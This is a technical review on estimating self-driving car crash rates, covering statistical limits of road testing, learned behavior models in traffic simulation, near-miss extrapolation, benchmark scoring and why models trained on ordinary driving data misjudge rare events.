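# Rare events in learned behavior models, and estimating failure rates from near misses

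## Background: failure rates, behavior models and near misses

An automated system's failure rate is its expected number of failures per unit of distance, time or use. For a self-driving car, the failures of most concern are collisions, and whoever decides whether the car may carry the public wants to know its collision rate before it has had many collisions. Engineers have two main ways to estimate this rate early. They can run the car's software in simulated traffic, where a statistical model simulates the other drivers, or they can record how often the real car nearly collides and extrapolate from these near misses to collisions. Either way, the estimate depends on events that are rare or absent in the data.

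An early estimate of a failure rate has to replace the evidence that comes from long use in service, such as the driving record of the robotaxi operator Waymo. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It puts its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death at 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The difference is clear without a model, but it took hundreds of millions of miles among the public to establish, and Waymo's figure averages over all the software that the fleet ran in that time. *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, points out that driving the necessary distance again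 before every release does not scale. The agent under test, meaning the automated system whose failure rate someone wants to estimate, changes with each release, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

### How often human drivers crash

The usual benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, which is about one crash per million miles, though this figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Two papers from the same group at the University of Michigan use different values. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues) gives 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, while *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 3.00 × 10⁻⁶.

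Much of the spread in crash rates comes from differences in what is counted. According to Waymo, US police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The second rate is the right one to compare with a robotaxi fleet's, since the operator counts its own vehicles. A federal estimate that Waymo cites is that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Rates also vary by place. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles for human drivers in the urban areas where Waymo ran, excluding freeways. Severity makes the largest difference. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives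 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but only 1.09 deaths.

### Why counting is slow

Suppose that accidents happen independently of one another at a constant average rate λ per hour. The number of accidents in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, and the probability of having none is exp(−λT). A tester who wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ must drive long enough that a car with exactly that rate would get through without an accident only 5% of the time:

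exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and T ≈ 3/λ.

Åsljung uses a limit of one accident per million hours as an example. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives three million hours without an accident, which would take a hundred cars, driving day and night, almost three and a half years. If the test plan allows one accident, the condition becomes exp(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, and T rises to about 4.7 million hours.

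The same rule works for distance. Three million crash-free miles would show a rate below one crash per million miles, and a developer can drive that far. But Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fatality rate no worse than the human one takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour. This would only put an upper limit on the rate. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would require 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Measuring the rate takes longer for a safer car because the events being counted happen less often.

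Teoh and colleagues read Waymo's crash reports up to the end of 2024 one by one and judged that 64 of them, in about 50 million driverless miles, described something a reasonable person might have reported to police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with a confidence interval entirely below that rate. None of the crashes was fatal. Human drivers in the same places had about 0.022 fatal-crash involvements per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have had a one-in-three chance of recording none. Waymo had therefore driven enough miles to compare its overall crash rate with that of human drivers, but far too few to compare fatal crashes. Outsiders cannot compare even overall crash rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

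### Simulation and the model of everyone else

Simulation replaces road miles with computed ones. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the general form of the calculation. Let x stand for everything the surroundings do in the course of one run: a driver ahead brakes, a pedestrian steps out. Let f(x) be the sequence of events that follows when the agent meets x, and let ψ be the safety requirement, here the absence of a collision. The probability of failure is then the expected value

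P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}] = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx,

where the indicator 1{·} equals 1 if the run violates the requirement and 0 if it does not. When failures are rare, dividing by the average length of a run in miles turns this probability into a failure rate per mile.

The agent affects the formula through f, and its surroundings, including other people, affect it through p(x), the probability that they behave in a particular way. Experts can write p(x) by hand, or engineers can learn it from records of real behavior. A behavior model is a probabilistic model, learned from such records, of how these people and surroundings will act. A simulated failure rate therefore depends on both the agent and the assumed behavior of everything around it. Suppose a car collides only when the driver in front brakes at full force with a short gap behind. If the behavior model makes that combination ten times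 too rare, the estimated collision rate will be ten times too low, even though the car's software has not changed.

Liu and colleagues obtained a rate in this way for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They tested it in simulated traffic modeled on human driving data and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about a thousand times the human rate. To avoid simulating billions of uneventful miles, they used importance sampling, which makes dangerous behavior by other road users more frequent in the simulation and then gives the resulting crashes less weight to correct for the increased frequency. This does not correct errors in p(x), so the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the behavior model.

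How much this matters depends on what causes an agent's failures. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. A behavior model that is accurate for ordinary traffic may be good enough to estimate the failure rate of an agent that crashes about every 330 miles. But as developers fix the ordinary failures, a growing share of the remaining ones will probably require unusual behavior by another road user. The estimate then depends on the tail of the behavior model, which is the low-probability end of the distribution, where the extreme values lie.

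Cut-ins, in which one car changes lanes in front of another, show how little data there is on rare behavior. The Michigan group extracted 11,701 of them from a public dataset and graded its test cases by how hard the agent would have to brake, compared with human braking in such events. The hardest grade it counted as feasible was braking that humans reached in fewer than 1% of cases. One percent of the sample is about 117 cut-ins, enough to draw a rough distribution. Behavior that occurs once in a million cut-ins would most likely not appear in the sample.

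### How a behavior model learns, and from what

Many traffic simulators replay recorded traffic or move the other vehicles by hand-written rules. Replayed drivers cannot respond to anything the agent does, and simple rules miss much of how people drive. A learned behavior model starts from recorded trajectories, which list the positions and headings of road users at short intervals. At each moment t the recording holds a situation s_t and the action a_t that people took next. The model assigns that action a probability p_θ(a_t | s_t), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and training looks for the θ that makes the sum

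Σ log p_θ(a_t | s_t)

over the whole recording as large as possible. This is maximum likelihood: the best model is the one under which the recorded behavior was most probable. Imitation learning is the broader name for training a model to copy recorded behavior, by this criterion or a related one.

To generate traffic, the simulator draws an action for each road user from the model, moves them all accordingly, feeds the new situation back into the model and repeats. This process is called a rollout. Yan and colleagues built a simulator of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The first two seconds come from a recording, each later step covers 0.4 seconds, and a full episode lasts an hour, or 9,000 steps. Small errors can build up over so many steps and spread from one vehicle to the next, until simulated cars leave the road or collide in ways that real ones do not. The group found that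 its network alone matched ordinary driving well but produced unrealistically high crash rates. A simulation can also have too few crashes, and make the agent look safer than it is, if simulated drivers keep different distances from one another than real drivers do.

The recordings contain few crashes or none. A thousand hours of driving at 25 miles per hour covers 25,000 miles. At one crash per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.025. Yan and colleagues note that most public datasets lack real safety-critical events. They had some only because roadside sensors recorded a roundabout with the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. If the recordings contain no crashes, the likelihood has no terms for them, and the probability the model assigns to behavior that leads to a crash is a by-product of fitting everything else.

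Anyone who estimates a collision rate from this kind of simulation therefore assumes that a model trained on ordinary driving gives rare behavior roughly its true probability, including behavior that appears in no recording. The simulated car must also match the real one, including its sensors and brakes. Åsljung holds that simulation can be used only if the models of both the system and its environment have been validated.

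### Near misses and extrapolation

The other alternative to counting failures directly needs no behavior model, because real people supply the behavior. Engineers drive the actual car in real traffic and measure how close each encounter came to a collision. One such measure is the time-to-collision, the time left until impact if both parties had kept moving as they were. A near miss is an encounter that came close by such a measure without ending in a collision. Near misses greatly outnumber collisions, so a feasible amount of driving yields enough of them to fit a distribution.

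Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, extends the estimate from near misses to collisions. Civil engineers were the first to use it, to estimate from historical records the forces a structure would have to withstand over a long life. They had to plan for loads larger than any yet observed, and estimating collision rates likewise requires extrapolating beyond the observed encounters. One fits a curve to the most extreme encounters (for amounts above a threshold, the generalized Pareto distribution), extends it to the point of contact, and estimates how often the car would reach that point. Åsljung includes a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty of the extrapolation.

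This procedure also makes assumptions about events that nobody has observed. It assumes that the tail keeps its fitted shape beyond the closest recorded near miss, and that collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. If most near misses involve attentive drivers who brake late, while most collisions involve drivers who never looked up, then even plentiful data on the first kind of event will help little in estimating the rate of the second. The near misses must also come from the agent under test, in the conditions in which it will operate, so a new release still requires new driving, though much less than counting collisions would. Åsljung had no complete automated vehicle to test and checked the extrapolation on data from human drivers, whose crash statistics are available for comparison. Extreme value theory can also be applied to near misses from a simulation,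 but any errors in how the behavior model represents the ways people get into near misses will then carry over into the extrapolation.

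## What it means for a behavior model to be accurate about rare events

Tail fidelity is how closely a behavior model's probabilities for rare behaviors match the real ones. To put a number on it, one has to choose a rare behavior A (braking harder than 6 m/s², say), the situations in which to count it, and a unit of exposure such as a mile or an encounter. Tail fidelity for A is then a matter of how close this ratio is to 1:

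r(A) = P_real(A) / P_model(A).

A ratio of 100 means that the model produces the behavior a hundred times too rarely, and a ratio of 0.01 means that it produces the behavior a hundred times too often. A model's tail fidelity varies with the behavior and the setting. It may be accurate for braking at 6 m/s² and badly wrong at 8 m/s², or accurate on highways and wrong at roundabouts. For a failure-rate estimate, the relevant A is the set of behaviors that make the agent under test fail, and that set changes with the agent's software.

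Accuracy about rare events is different from ordinary realism, which is how closely typical simulated traffic resembles typical real traffic. A model can do well on ordinary realism while its collisions are very inaccurate. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) compared seven traffic simulators by how well their accelerations and jerks matched recorded driving, and separately by how often their vehicles collided. The simulator that ranked fourth for realism had the most collisions, and the one that ranked fifth had the second fewest.

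A model's ability to produce crashes is not evidence that it is accurate about rare events either. Each simulated crash can look plausible while crashes happen a thousand times too often. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested simulators that had learned from Waymo's public recordings. In two leading simulators, the distributions of speeds and of gaps between road users differed from the real ones by only about 0.01 and 0.005, on a scale that runs from 0 to at most 1. Yet about 15% of the eight-second simulated scenes contained a collision, and over 3% of the moving road users were in one. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 0.056 miles in eight seconds, so at 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, its chance of crashing in that time is about two in ten million. Replayed recordings also show 0.56% of moving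 road users colliding, presumably because of errors in the recorded positions. Even after subtracting that share, the simulated rate is roughly a hundred thousand times too high.

A third property is coverage, the number of different kinds of situation a simulator can produce. A developer can use a catalog of dangerous situations to see how the agent copes with each, but cannot calculate a failure rate from the results without knowing how often each situation occurs. Some methods increase coverage but distort these frequencies. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues add a term during sampling that makes simultaneous rollouts differ more from one another. This helps in a search for weaknesses, but unusual futures no longer occur in proportion to their probabilities under the trained model.

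### One variable, several at once, several in a row

A model can be accurate about a single variable, such as how hard drivers brake, and still be wrong about combinations. The joint tail consists of rare combinations at one moment, such as a driver braking hard while the driver behind is looking away. The tail over time consists of several unusual actions in a row. Most collisions probably fall in one of these two tails, since a hard brake does little harm if the driver behind is watching and has room.

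Suppose that lead drivers brake hard in 1 of every 10,000 minutes of car-following, and that following drivers look away from the road 5% of the time. A model that has both figures exactly right but draws the two independently will produce hard braking while the follower looks away in 5 of every million minutes. But a wreck on the shoulder makes lead drivers brake and also distracts the drivers behind them. If followers are looking away in 25% of the moments when the leader brakes hard, the real figure is 25 per million, five times the model's. Checking braking and attention separately would not reveal this error.

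The error from assuming independence can grow quickly with the number of conditions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, object that simulators almost always randomize physical parameters independently, so they don't produce combinations such as low tire grip, delayed braking and poor visibility at a realistic rate. None of the three values needs to be extreme on its own. If each condition holds 1% of the time and they are independent, all three occur together one time in a million. If visibility is instead poor in 30% of the cases with low grip, and braking is delayed in 10% of the cases with both, the rate is 300 in a million.

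A model's probability for a sequence of events can be wrong by far more than its probability for a single step. For example, a model might move in half-second steps and give a following driver a 5% chance of not reacting at each step, which is the correct average. If it treats the steps as independent, the chance of five steps without a reaction, or 2.5 seconds, is 0.05⁵, about 3 in ten million. But a real driver who is looking at a phone will probably still be looking at it half a second later. If a driver who hasn't reacted has an 80% chance of not reacting at the next step either, the probability becomes 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, some 65,000 times as high. Learned models do better than this because they use each road user's recent motion, which can show some signs of inattention, but the recordings do not show where anyone is looking.

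### Why a good overall fit can hide a tail error

A common measure of the difference between a real distribution P and a modeled distribution Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Each outcome contributes the logarithm of its probability ratio, weighted by how often the outcome really occurs, and this weighting makes rare outcomes nearly invisible.

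Take an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁶ to which the model gives 10⁻⁸, and suppose that the model is otherwise perfect. There are two outcomes, the event and its absence:

D = 10⁻⁶ ln(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁸) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) ln[(1 − 10⁻⁶) / (1 − 10⁻⁸)]
≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ − 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

A hundredfold error in the event's probability adds 3.6 millionths of a nat to the KL divergence. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted two curves to the random part of drivers' accelerations and found average divergences of 0.423 and 0.198. The difference between those two values is about 60,000 times as large as the divergence from the hundredfold error. The Hellinger distance, which Yan and colleagues use alongside KL divergence and which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.0006 for the same event.

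Maximum likelihood training is also insensitive to errors on rare events, because maximizing the average log-likelihood amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data. A finite test set can even favor the less accurate model. In 44,520 test scenes, an event with a probability of one in a million per scene has a 96% chance of not occurring at all. If it does not occur, a model that makes it a hundred times too rare gets a slightly higher likelihood than the accurate one, because it assigns more probability to what did occur. The accurate model gets the higher likelihood only in the remaining 4% of cases.

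### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The figure of 44,520 scenes comes from the best-known public test of simulated traffic, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues introduced in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboard open.

An entrant receives a map and one second of recorded motion, and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times for every road user in the scene. Each scene has only one recorded continuation to compare these with. The scoring program looks at ten features under the current rules, which Waymo's *Sim Agents* page sets out: four of speed and acceleration, three of interaction with other road users and three of position on the road, including red-light running. For each road user and feature, the program builds a histogram of the simulated values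 and looks up the probability of the bin that holds the recorded value. It then averages over time steps t and combines the features j with fixed weights w_j:

m_j = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p̂_j(k_t)], score = Σ w_j m_j.

Here k_t is the bin of the recorded value at step t, p̂_j is the share of simulated values in bin j, and T is the number of steps. The score is the average over all scenes, and higher is better. The program pools values from different times, so the order of actions within the eight seconds has no effect on a histogram. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver who brakes a second later than the recorded one is not penalized. As a result, the score hardly tests whether a model reproduces rare sequences of actions.

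The collision feature records whether each road user overlapped with anything at any point in each rollout. With 32 rollouts, the smallest collision frequency above zero is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, puts this feature's weight at 25% of the score, with another 25% for leaving the road. A model with a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ per rollout and a model with 10⁻⁸ would both produce 32 rollouts without a collision in nearly every scene. Their expected scores would differ by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, in favor of the one with fewer collisions.

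The time-to-collision (TTC) feature applies only to a vehicle and the one it is following, so it leaves out crossing paths at intersections. Scores on it also differ little between good and bad models. In the results of Montali and colleagues, replaying the true recordings scored 0.881, the best model scored 0.832, and an agent that placed road users at random scored 0.734.

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports the three best scores on the leaderboard as 0.7867, 0.7861 and 0.7856, with its own model first. The standard error of such a score is about 0.0003, so the leader's margin is about two standard errors. That margin is still more than two thousand times the 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ difference between the two collision probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model directly on the challenge's score, and concede that the top scores may be so close partly because of inadequacies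 in the score.

A higher score also does not reliably mean a lower collision rate. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, collided more often than models that scored lower. Wang and colleagues built a correction that steers simulated road users away from collisions and other abnormal behavior. It reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. They attribute the fall to the way the score rewards close imitation of recordings in which the cause of a driver's action is often out of view. That may be part of the reason, but the scores for speed and acceleration features fell more than those for interaction features, so the drop is not simply a penalty for colliding less.

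Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenes and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories, almost certainly because of labeling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. A policy that copied the recorded trajectories but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Most of the collisions that an entrant has to match are therefore false, and they outnumber real crashes by at least a hundred thousand to one.

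The length and setting of the rollouts matter too. The challenge's rollouts last eight seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up, and no new road users can enter a scene. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) compares simulators over longer periods and finds that those that add no new vehicles get better collision and time-to-collision scores because their roads gradually empty.

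Montali and colleagues warned that entrants who design their models to avoid collisions could be "trimming the tail of the distribution", since distracted drivers exist, and that the dataset has few examples from the tail. One entrant redrew any future that contained a collision, which can also delete collisions that the agent under test would have caused. There is also too little data to check the probability of one-in-a-million events. A full entry holds 1.4 million rollouts, enough to expect only one or two such events. The 44,520 recorded continuations last about 99 hours in total, in which a car at 25 miles per hour would drive about 2,500 miles. The score can expose a model whose cars collide in a tenth of its rollouts, but it gives practically no information about whether the model assigns the right probability to a real one-in-a-million event.

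### Measures of the tail itself

The most direct measure is the ratio r(A) with A defined by a cutoff. It is the observed share of cases beyond the cutoff divided by the share the model predicts. Chen and colleagues call their version RP5. They take the difference between a driver's actual acceleration and a neural network's prediction, divide it by the predicted standard deviation, and count how often the result is above 5 or below −5. On average the ratio was about 71,000 for a Gaussian (the bell curve) and 0.88 for their own heavier-tailed curve, even though the KL divergences of the two fits differed by only 0.225.

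It still covers only one variable at one moment. The cutoff may also be less extreme than it sounds. A standard Gaussian puts a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ beyond five standard deviations, so if that was the baseline, a ratio of 71,000 means that about 4% of the observed values lay beyond the cutoff. Ordinary recordings contain many such values, so a good ratio there doesn't show whether the curve is accurate for one-in-a-million events.

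With n independent events observed beyond the cutoff, the relative standard error of the ratio is about 1/√n. At 95% confidence, estimating the ratio to within a factor of two takes eight events, and estimating it to within 20% takes 96. Observing eight events takes about 8,000 encounters if the behavior occurs once in a thousand encounters, and about 8 million if it occurs once in a million. Recording ten frames a second does not provide more independent events, because a single hard brake fills many consecutive frames and still counts as one event.

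Quantile comparisons measure how hard the hardest 1% of braking is in reality and in the model, then the hardest 0.1%, and so on, rather than how often braking exceeds a cutoff. The Michigan group's sample of cut-ins has only about 12 events beyond the 0.1% level and about one beyond the 0.01% level, so the comparison becomes unreliable somewhere past one in a thousand. A small difference in quantiles can also mean a large error in probability. If braking becomes ten times rarer with each additional 1 m/s², a model whose quantiles are off by 1 m/s² has probabilities that are off by a factor of ten.

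Both methods extend to joint tails if the data include all the variables concerned, but they need a larger sample because the combination is rarer than each part alone. Comparing simulated crashes with crash records does not require listing the combinations, because a crash depends on all of them at once. Yan and colleagues compare the crash rate, the mix of crash types and the severity, which they estimate from the change in a vehicle's velocity at impact. The rate alone is weak evidence, since too many rear-end crashes can offset too few at crossings.

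Estimating a crash rate to within a factor of two takes about eight crashes, or about 8 million miles of real driving at one crash per million miles. For a crash type that makes up 10% of the total, it takes ten times as many miles. Estimating the rate of deaths takes far more driving, because at the rates in the RAND report, eight deaths correspond to about 1,400 reported crashes. Simulations also have to be long. Yan and colleagues used about 15,000 simulated hours for the crash measures at one roundabout, compared with 100 hours for speeds, gaps and near misses.

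Police records cover enough driving for such comparisons, but Li and colleagues point out that the records are coarse and rarely describe the seconds before impact. Studies that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars record those seconds, but even the large American study SHRP 2 captured only one to two thousand crashes over millions of miles. Most of those crashes were minor, and many lacked complete sensor data.

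## Why models fit to ordinary data misjudge rare behavior

A behavior model can misjudge rare behavior for at least six reasons, which bias its probabilities in different directions. Scarce data, an unsuitable distribution, the network architecture and the sampling settings mostly make the model underestimate how often rare behavior occurs. Errors that accumulate over a long simulation usually make collisions too frequent. When the recordings leave out a driver's state, such as distraction or sleepiness, the model tends to produce too many slight lapses and too few long ones. Because these errors can cancel, a simulated collision rate can look right even when the individual errors are large.

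### Scarce data

Suppose a behavior has probability q per encounter and the recordings contain N encounters, with Nq = 0.1. There is a 90% chance that the behavior never appears, which makes its observed frequency zero. In most of the other cases it appears once, and its observed frequency is 1/N, ten times the true value. The observed frequency is correct when averaged over many possible datasets, but in any single dataset it is either zero or at least ten times too high, and zero is about nine times as likely.

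A neural network extrapolates from milder cases as well as reproducing observed frequencies, so a developer might hope that one trained on thousands of moderate brakings has learned enough to get emergency stops right. Researchers can test this by removing known extremes from a large dataset, training a model on the rest and checking whether it predicts the removed cases. They can't test it for behavior that is missing from every dataset.

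Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran such a test on weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Their model, FourCastNet, is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere some hours ahead and then takes its own prediction as the next input, as a traffic simulator does in a rollout. They trained five versions on weather from 1979 to 2015:

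- one with all the data;
- one without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- a control that lost equally many samples at random but kept the strong cyclones;
- two that lost the strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

Five training runs of each version gave 25 models, and the group tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

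The models trained on all the data and the control models followed the storms' intensification fairly well, with some bias toward weak storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts fell below 970 hPa, the pressure of a Category 5 storm. The models trained without strong cyclones kept Lee above 980 hPa in every forecast and predicted that it would weaken at first. When the group started these models from the real state of an already strong storm, their forecasts drifted back toward the intensities in the training data. Their ordinary performance did not reveal this problem, because they predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks about as well as the other versions.

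Training on strong storms from another ocean helped. The models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that the tested storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though they have equally low pressures and were plentiful in the training data. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. If the result carries over to driving, recordings of emergencies in one city should improve a model of driving in another, but recordings of attentive drivers braking hard, however many, would do little to improve a model of drivers who never look at the road.

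Newer weather models have improved more at predicting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather center ECMWF. The best learned model gave more accurate probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it understated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. The historical data used for training also understate these winds, so rarity is probably not the only cause. More suitable training data seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model whose training data include a global database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it forecast track, intensity and size a day or more further ahead, on average, than the leading operational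 models could with the same accuracy.

### The assumed distribution

Many behavior models predict an average action and add random variation, usually assumed to be Gaussian. Ordinary data determine the Gaussian's width, which fixes the probability of large deviations. If real variation has a thicker tail, the model underestimates that probability, however much ordinary data it is fit to.

Chen and colleagues measured how large this error is for acceleration. Their neural network reads 2.4 seconds of traffic and predicts the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds later. Let δ be the probability that the residual, the prediction error in units of the predicted standard deviation, is larger than σ in either direction. Their "shifted power law" is

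|σ| = a(δ^k − 1), with a > 0 and k < 0,

or, solved for the probability,

δ = (1 + |σ|/a)^(1/k).

For large deviations, δ falls as a power of |σ|. With k = −0.25, a large deviation becomes about 16 times rarer when its size doubles. Under a Gaussian, a deviation of ten standard deviations is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than one of five.

The formula is a generalized Pareto distribution, mirrored around zero, with scale −ak and shape parameter ξ = −k. A tail is heavy if ξ > 0, exponential if ξ = 0, and ends at a finite limit if ξ < 0. Since k is negative, the tails are always heavy. Extreme value theory justifies the generalized Pareto form only for amounts above a high threshold. Chen and colleagues fit it to all the residuals, so the same two parameters must describe both ordinary and extreme residuals.

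The data on human drivers come from drone recordings. The highD dataset covers over 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours at six places on German highways, and the recordings taken from the CitySim dataset cover two American intersections and a Chinese freeway. The data on automated vehicles come from Waymo, the Argoverse 2 dataset and several smaller collections. Many of the smaller collections recorded commercial cars on adaptive cruise control, which only keeps a distance from the car ahead. The law fit well overall, with an average R² of about 0.97 and a worst case of 0.74.

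The ratio of real to predicted deviations beyond five standard deviations averages about 71,000 for the Gaussian and 0.88 for the power law, but it varies widely between datasets. At one highD site, the Gaussian fit sideways acceleration better overall, with a KL divergence of 0.057 against 0.294 for the power law, but it underestimated the frequency of these deviations by a factor of about 5,300. The power law overestimated it by a factor of 3.6.

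Most of the improvement comes from giving up the Gaussian rather than from using this particular power law. The Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail, underestimated the frequency of large deviations by a factor of 12 to 27, depending on the group of datasets. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, underestimated it by a factor of 3.5 to 8. The comparison also favors the power law, because Chen and colleagues fitted its two parameters to each dataset but fixed the standard deviation of the other distributions at one.

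The study then simulated traffic, with each vehicle drawing a new acceleration every 0.2 seconds. With Gaussian variation, the simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with the study's benchmark of about 2 for real human drivers. For vehicles modeled on the Waymo data, the power law gave 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.6 to 1.0, and the Gaussian rate was again significantly too low.

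The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The test statistic reported for the human drivers implies that the power-law simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles, with about four crashes. Four crashes in that distance are consistent with a true rate of about 0.9 to 8 per million miles. The benchmark also comes from American statistics, while the simulated traffic is modeled on German highways. Still, the result shows that the choice of distribution can determine whether a simulation produces any crashes.

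#### Objections to the power law

The simulation draws the residual for each time step independently. A deviation of −8 m/s² for one 0.2-second step slows a car by only 1.6 m/s, whereas a real emergency stop lasts several seconds. The network's inputs include each vehicle's recent accelerations, so it may continue a braking maneuver that has begun. But if real drivers' residuals stay large for seconds at a time, independent draws make long deviations too rare.

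The study also describes no cap on the simulated accelerations, though real vehicles have physical limits. At the sixth highD site, the fitted values for acceleration along the road are a = 0.51 and k = −0.573, so under the fitted law about 1 residual in 10,000 is beyond 100 standard deviations. At five draws per second, a simulated car would have a residual that large roughly every half hour. If the predicted standard deviation were 0.1 m/s², the deviation would be over 10 m/s², about the most that tires can deliver on a dry road. With a larger standard deviation, it would be physically impossible. The simulation may therefore get a realistic number of crashes partly from accelerations that no car could produce, while missing crashes from long lapses.

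Some of the extremes may be measurement errors. Acceleration is computed from differences between successive positions, which magnify small position errors. If one position in a series with 0.2-second steps is wrong by 2 centimeters, the computed acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s², unless smoothing removes the error. One of the study's results also suggests that something other than behavior contributes to the tail. Chen and colleagues analyzed a car whose controller computed acceleration from speed and distance by a fixed rule, with no randomness. With the parameter a fixed at 5, the fitted |k| was 0.127, lower than the average of 0.209 for the other automated vehicles but still well above zero. The remaining tail must come from sensors, the car's mechanical response or the network's prediction errors.

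The network can also predict standard deviations that are too small. The results for the Laplace distribution imply that, on average, about 1% to 2% of residuals lay beyond five predicted standard deviations. For MicroSimACC, a set of tests with Toyota Corollas on cruise control, the same calculation gives about 12%. Chebyshev's inequality limits this share to 4% for any distribution whose mean and standard deviation are correct. Part of the Gaussian's failure on MicroSimACC therefore comes from wrong standard deviations, which a better network could fix without a heavy-tailed distribution. Where |k| is 0.5 or more, as for Argoverse 2 (0.81), the fitted distribution has infinite variance, although the method assumes that residuals have a standard deviation of one.

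None of this justifies using the Gaussian, because it errs in the same direction in every dataset. But a good fit to the residuals does not show that the largest residuals reflect actual driver behavior.

### The network's architecture

Many generative models draw random noise Z, usually Gaussian, and pass it through a network T, so that T(Z) is the simulated action. Most such networks are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their slope has an upper limit. For some constant L,

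|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y.

Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, proved that a Lipschitz map of light-tailed noise has a light-tailed output. Here light-tailed means that the expected value of exp(λ|Z|) is finite for some λ > 0, as it is for a Gaussian. The reason is short. Because the slope is at most L, |T(Z)| can be no larger than |T(0)| + L|Z|, and so

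P(|T(Z)| > t) ≤ P(|Z| > (t − |T(0)|)/L).

The network can stretch the noise by a factor of L, but the output's tail shrinks at least as fast as the tail of the stretched noise.

Suppose the target distribution has a heavy tail, with P(X > x) = 1/x². To produce it from Gaussian noise, a network must map 3 to about 27, 4 to about 178 and 5 to about 1,870, so that each value keeps its probability of being exceeded. The average slope is about 150 between 3 and 4 and about 1,700 between 4 and 5, and it keeps growing without limit. A Lipschitz network has a bounded slope, so beyond some point it produces extreme values too rarely.

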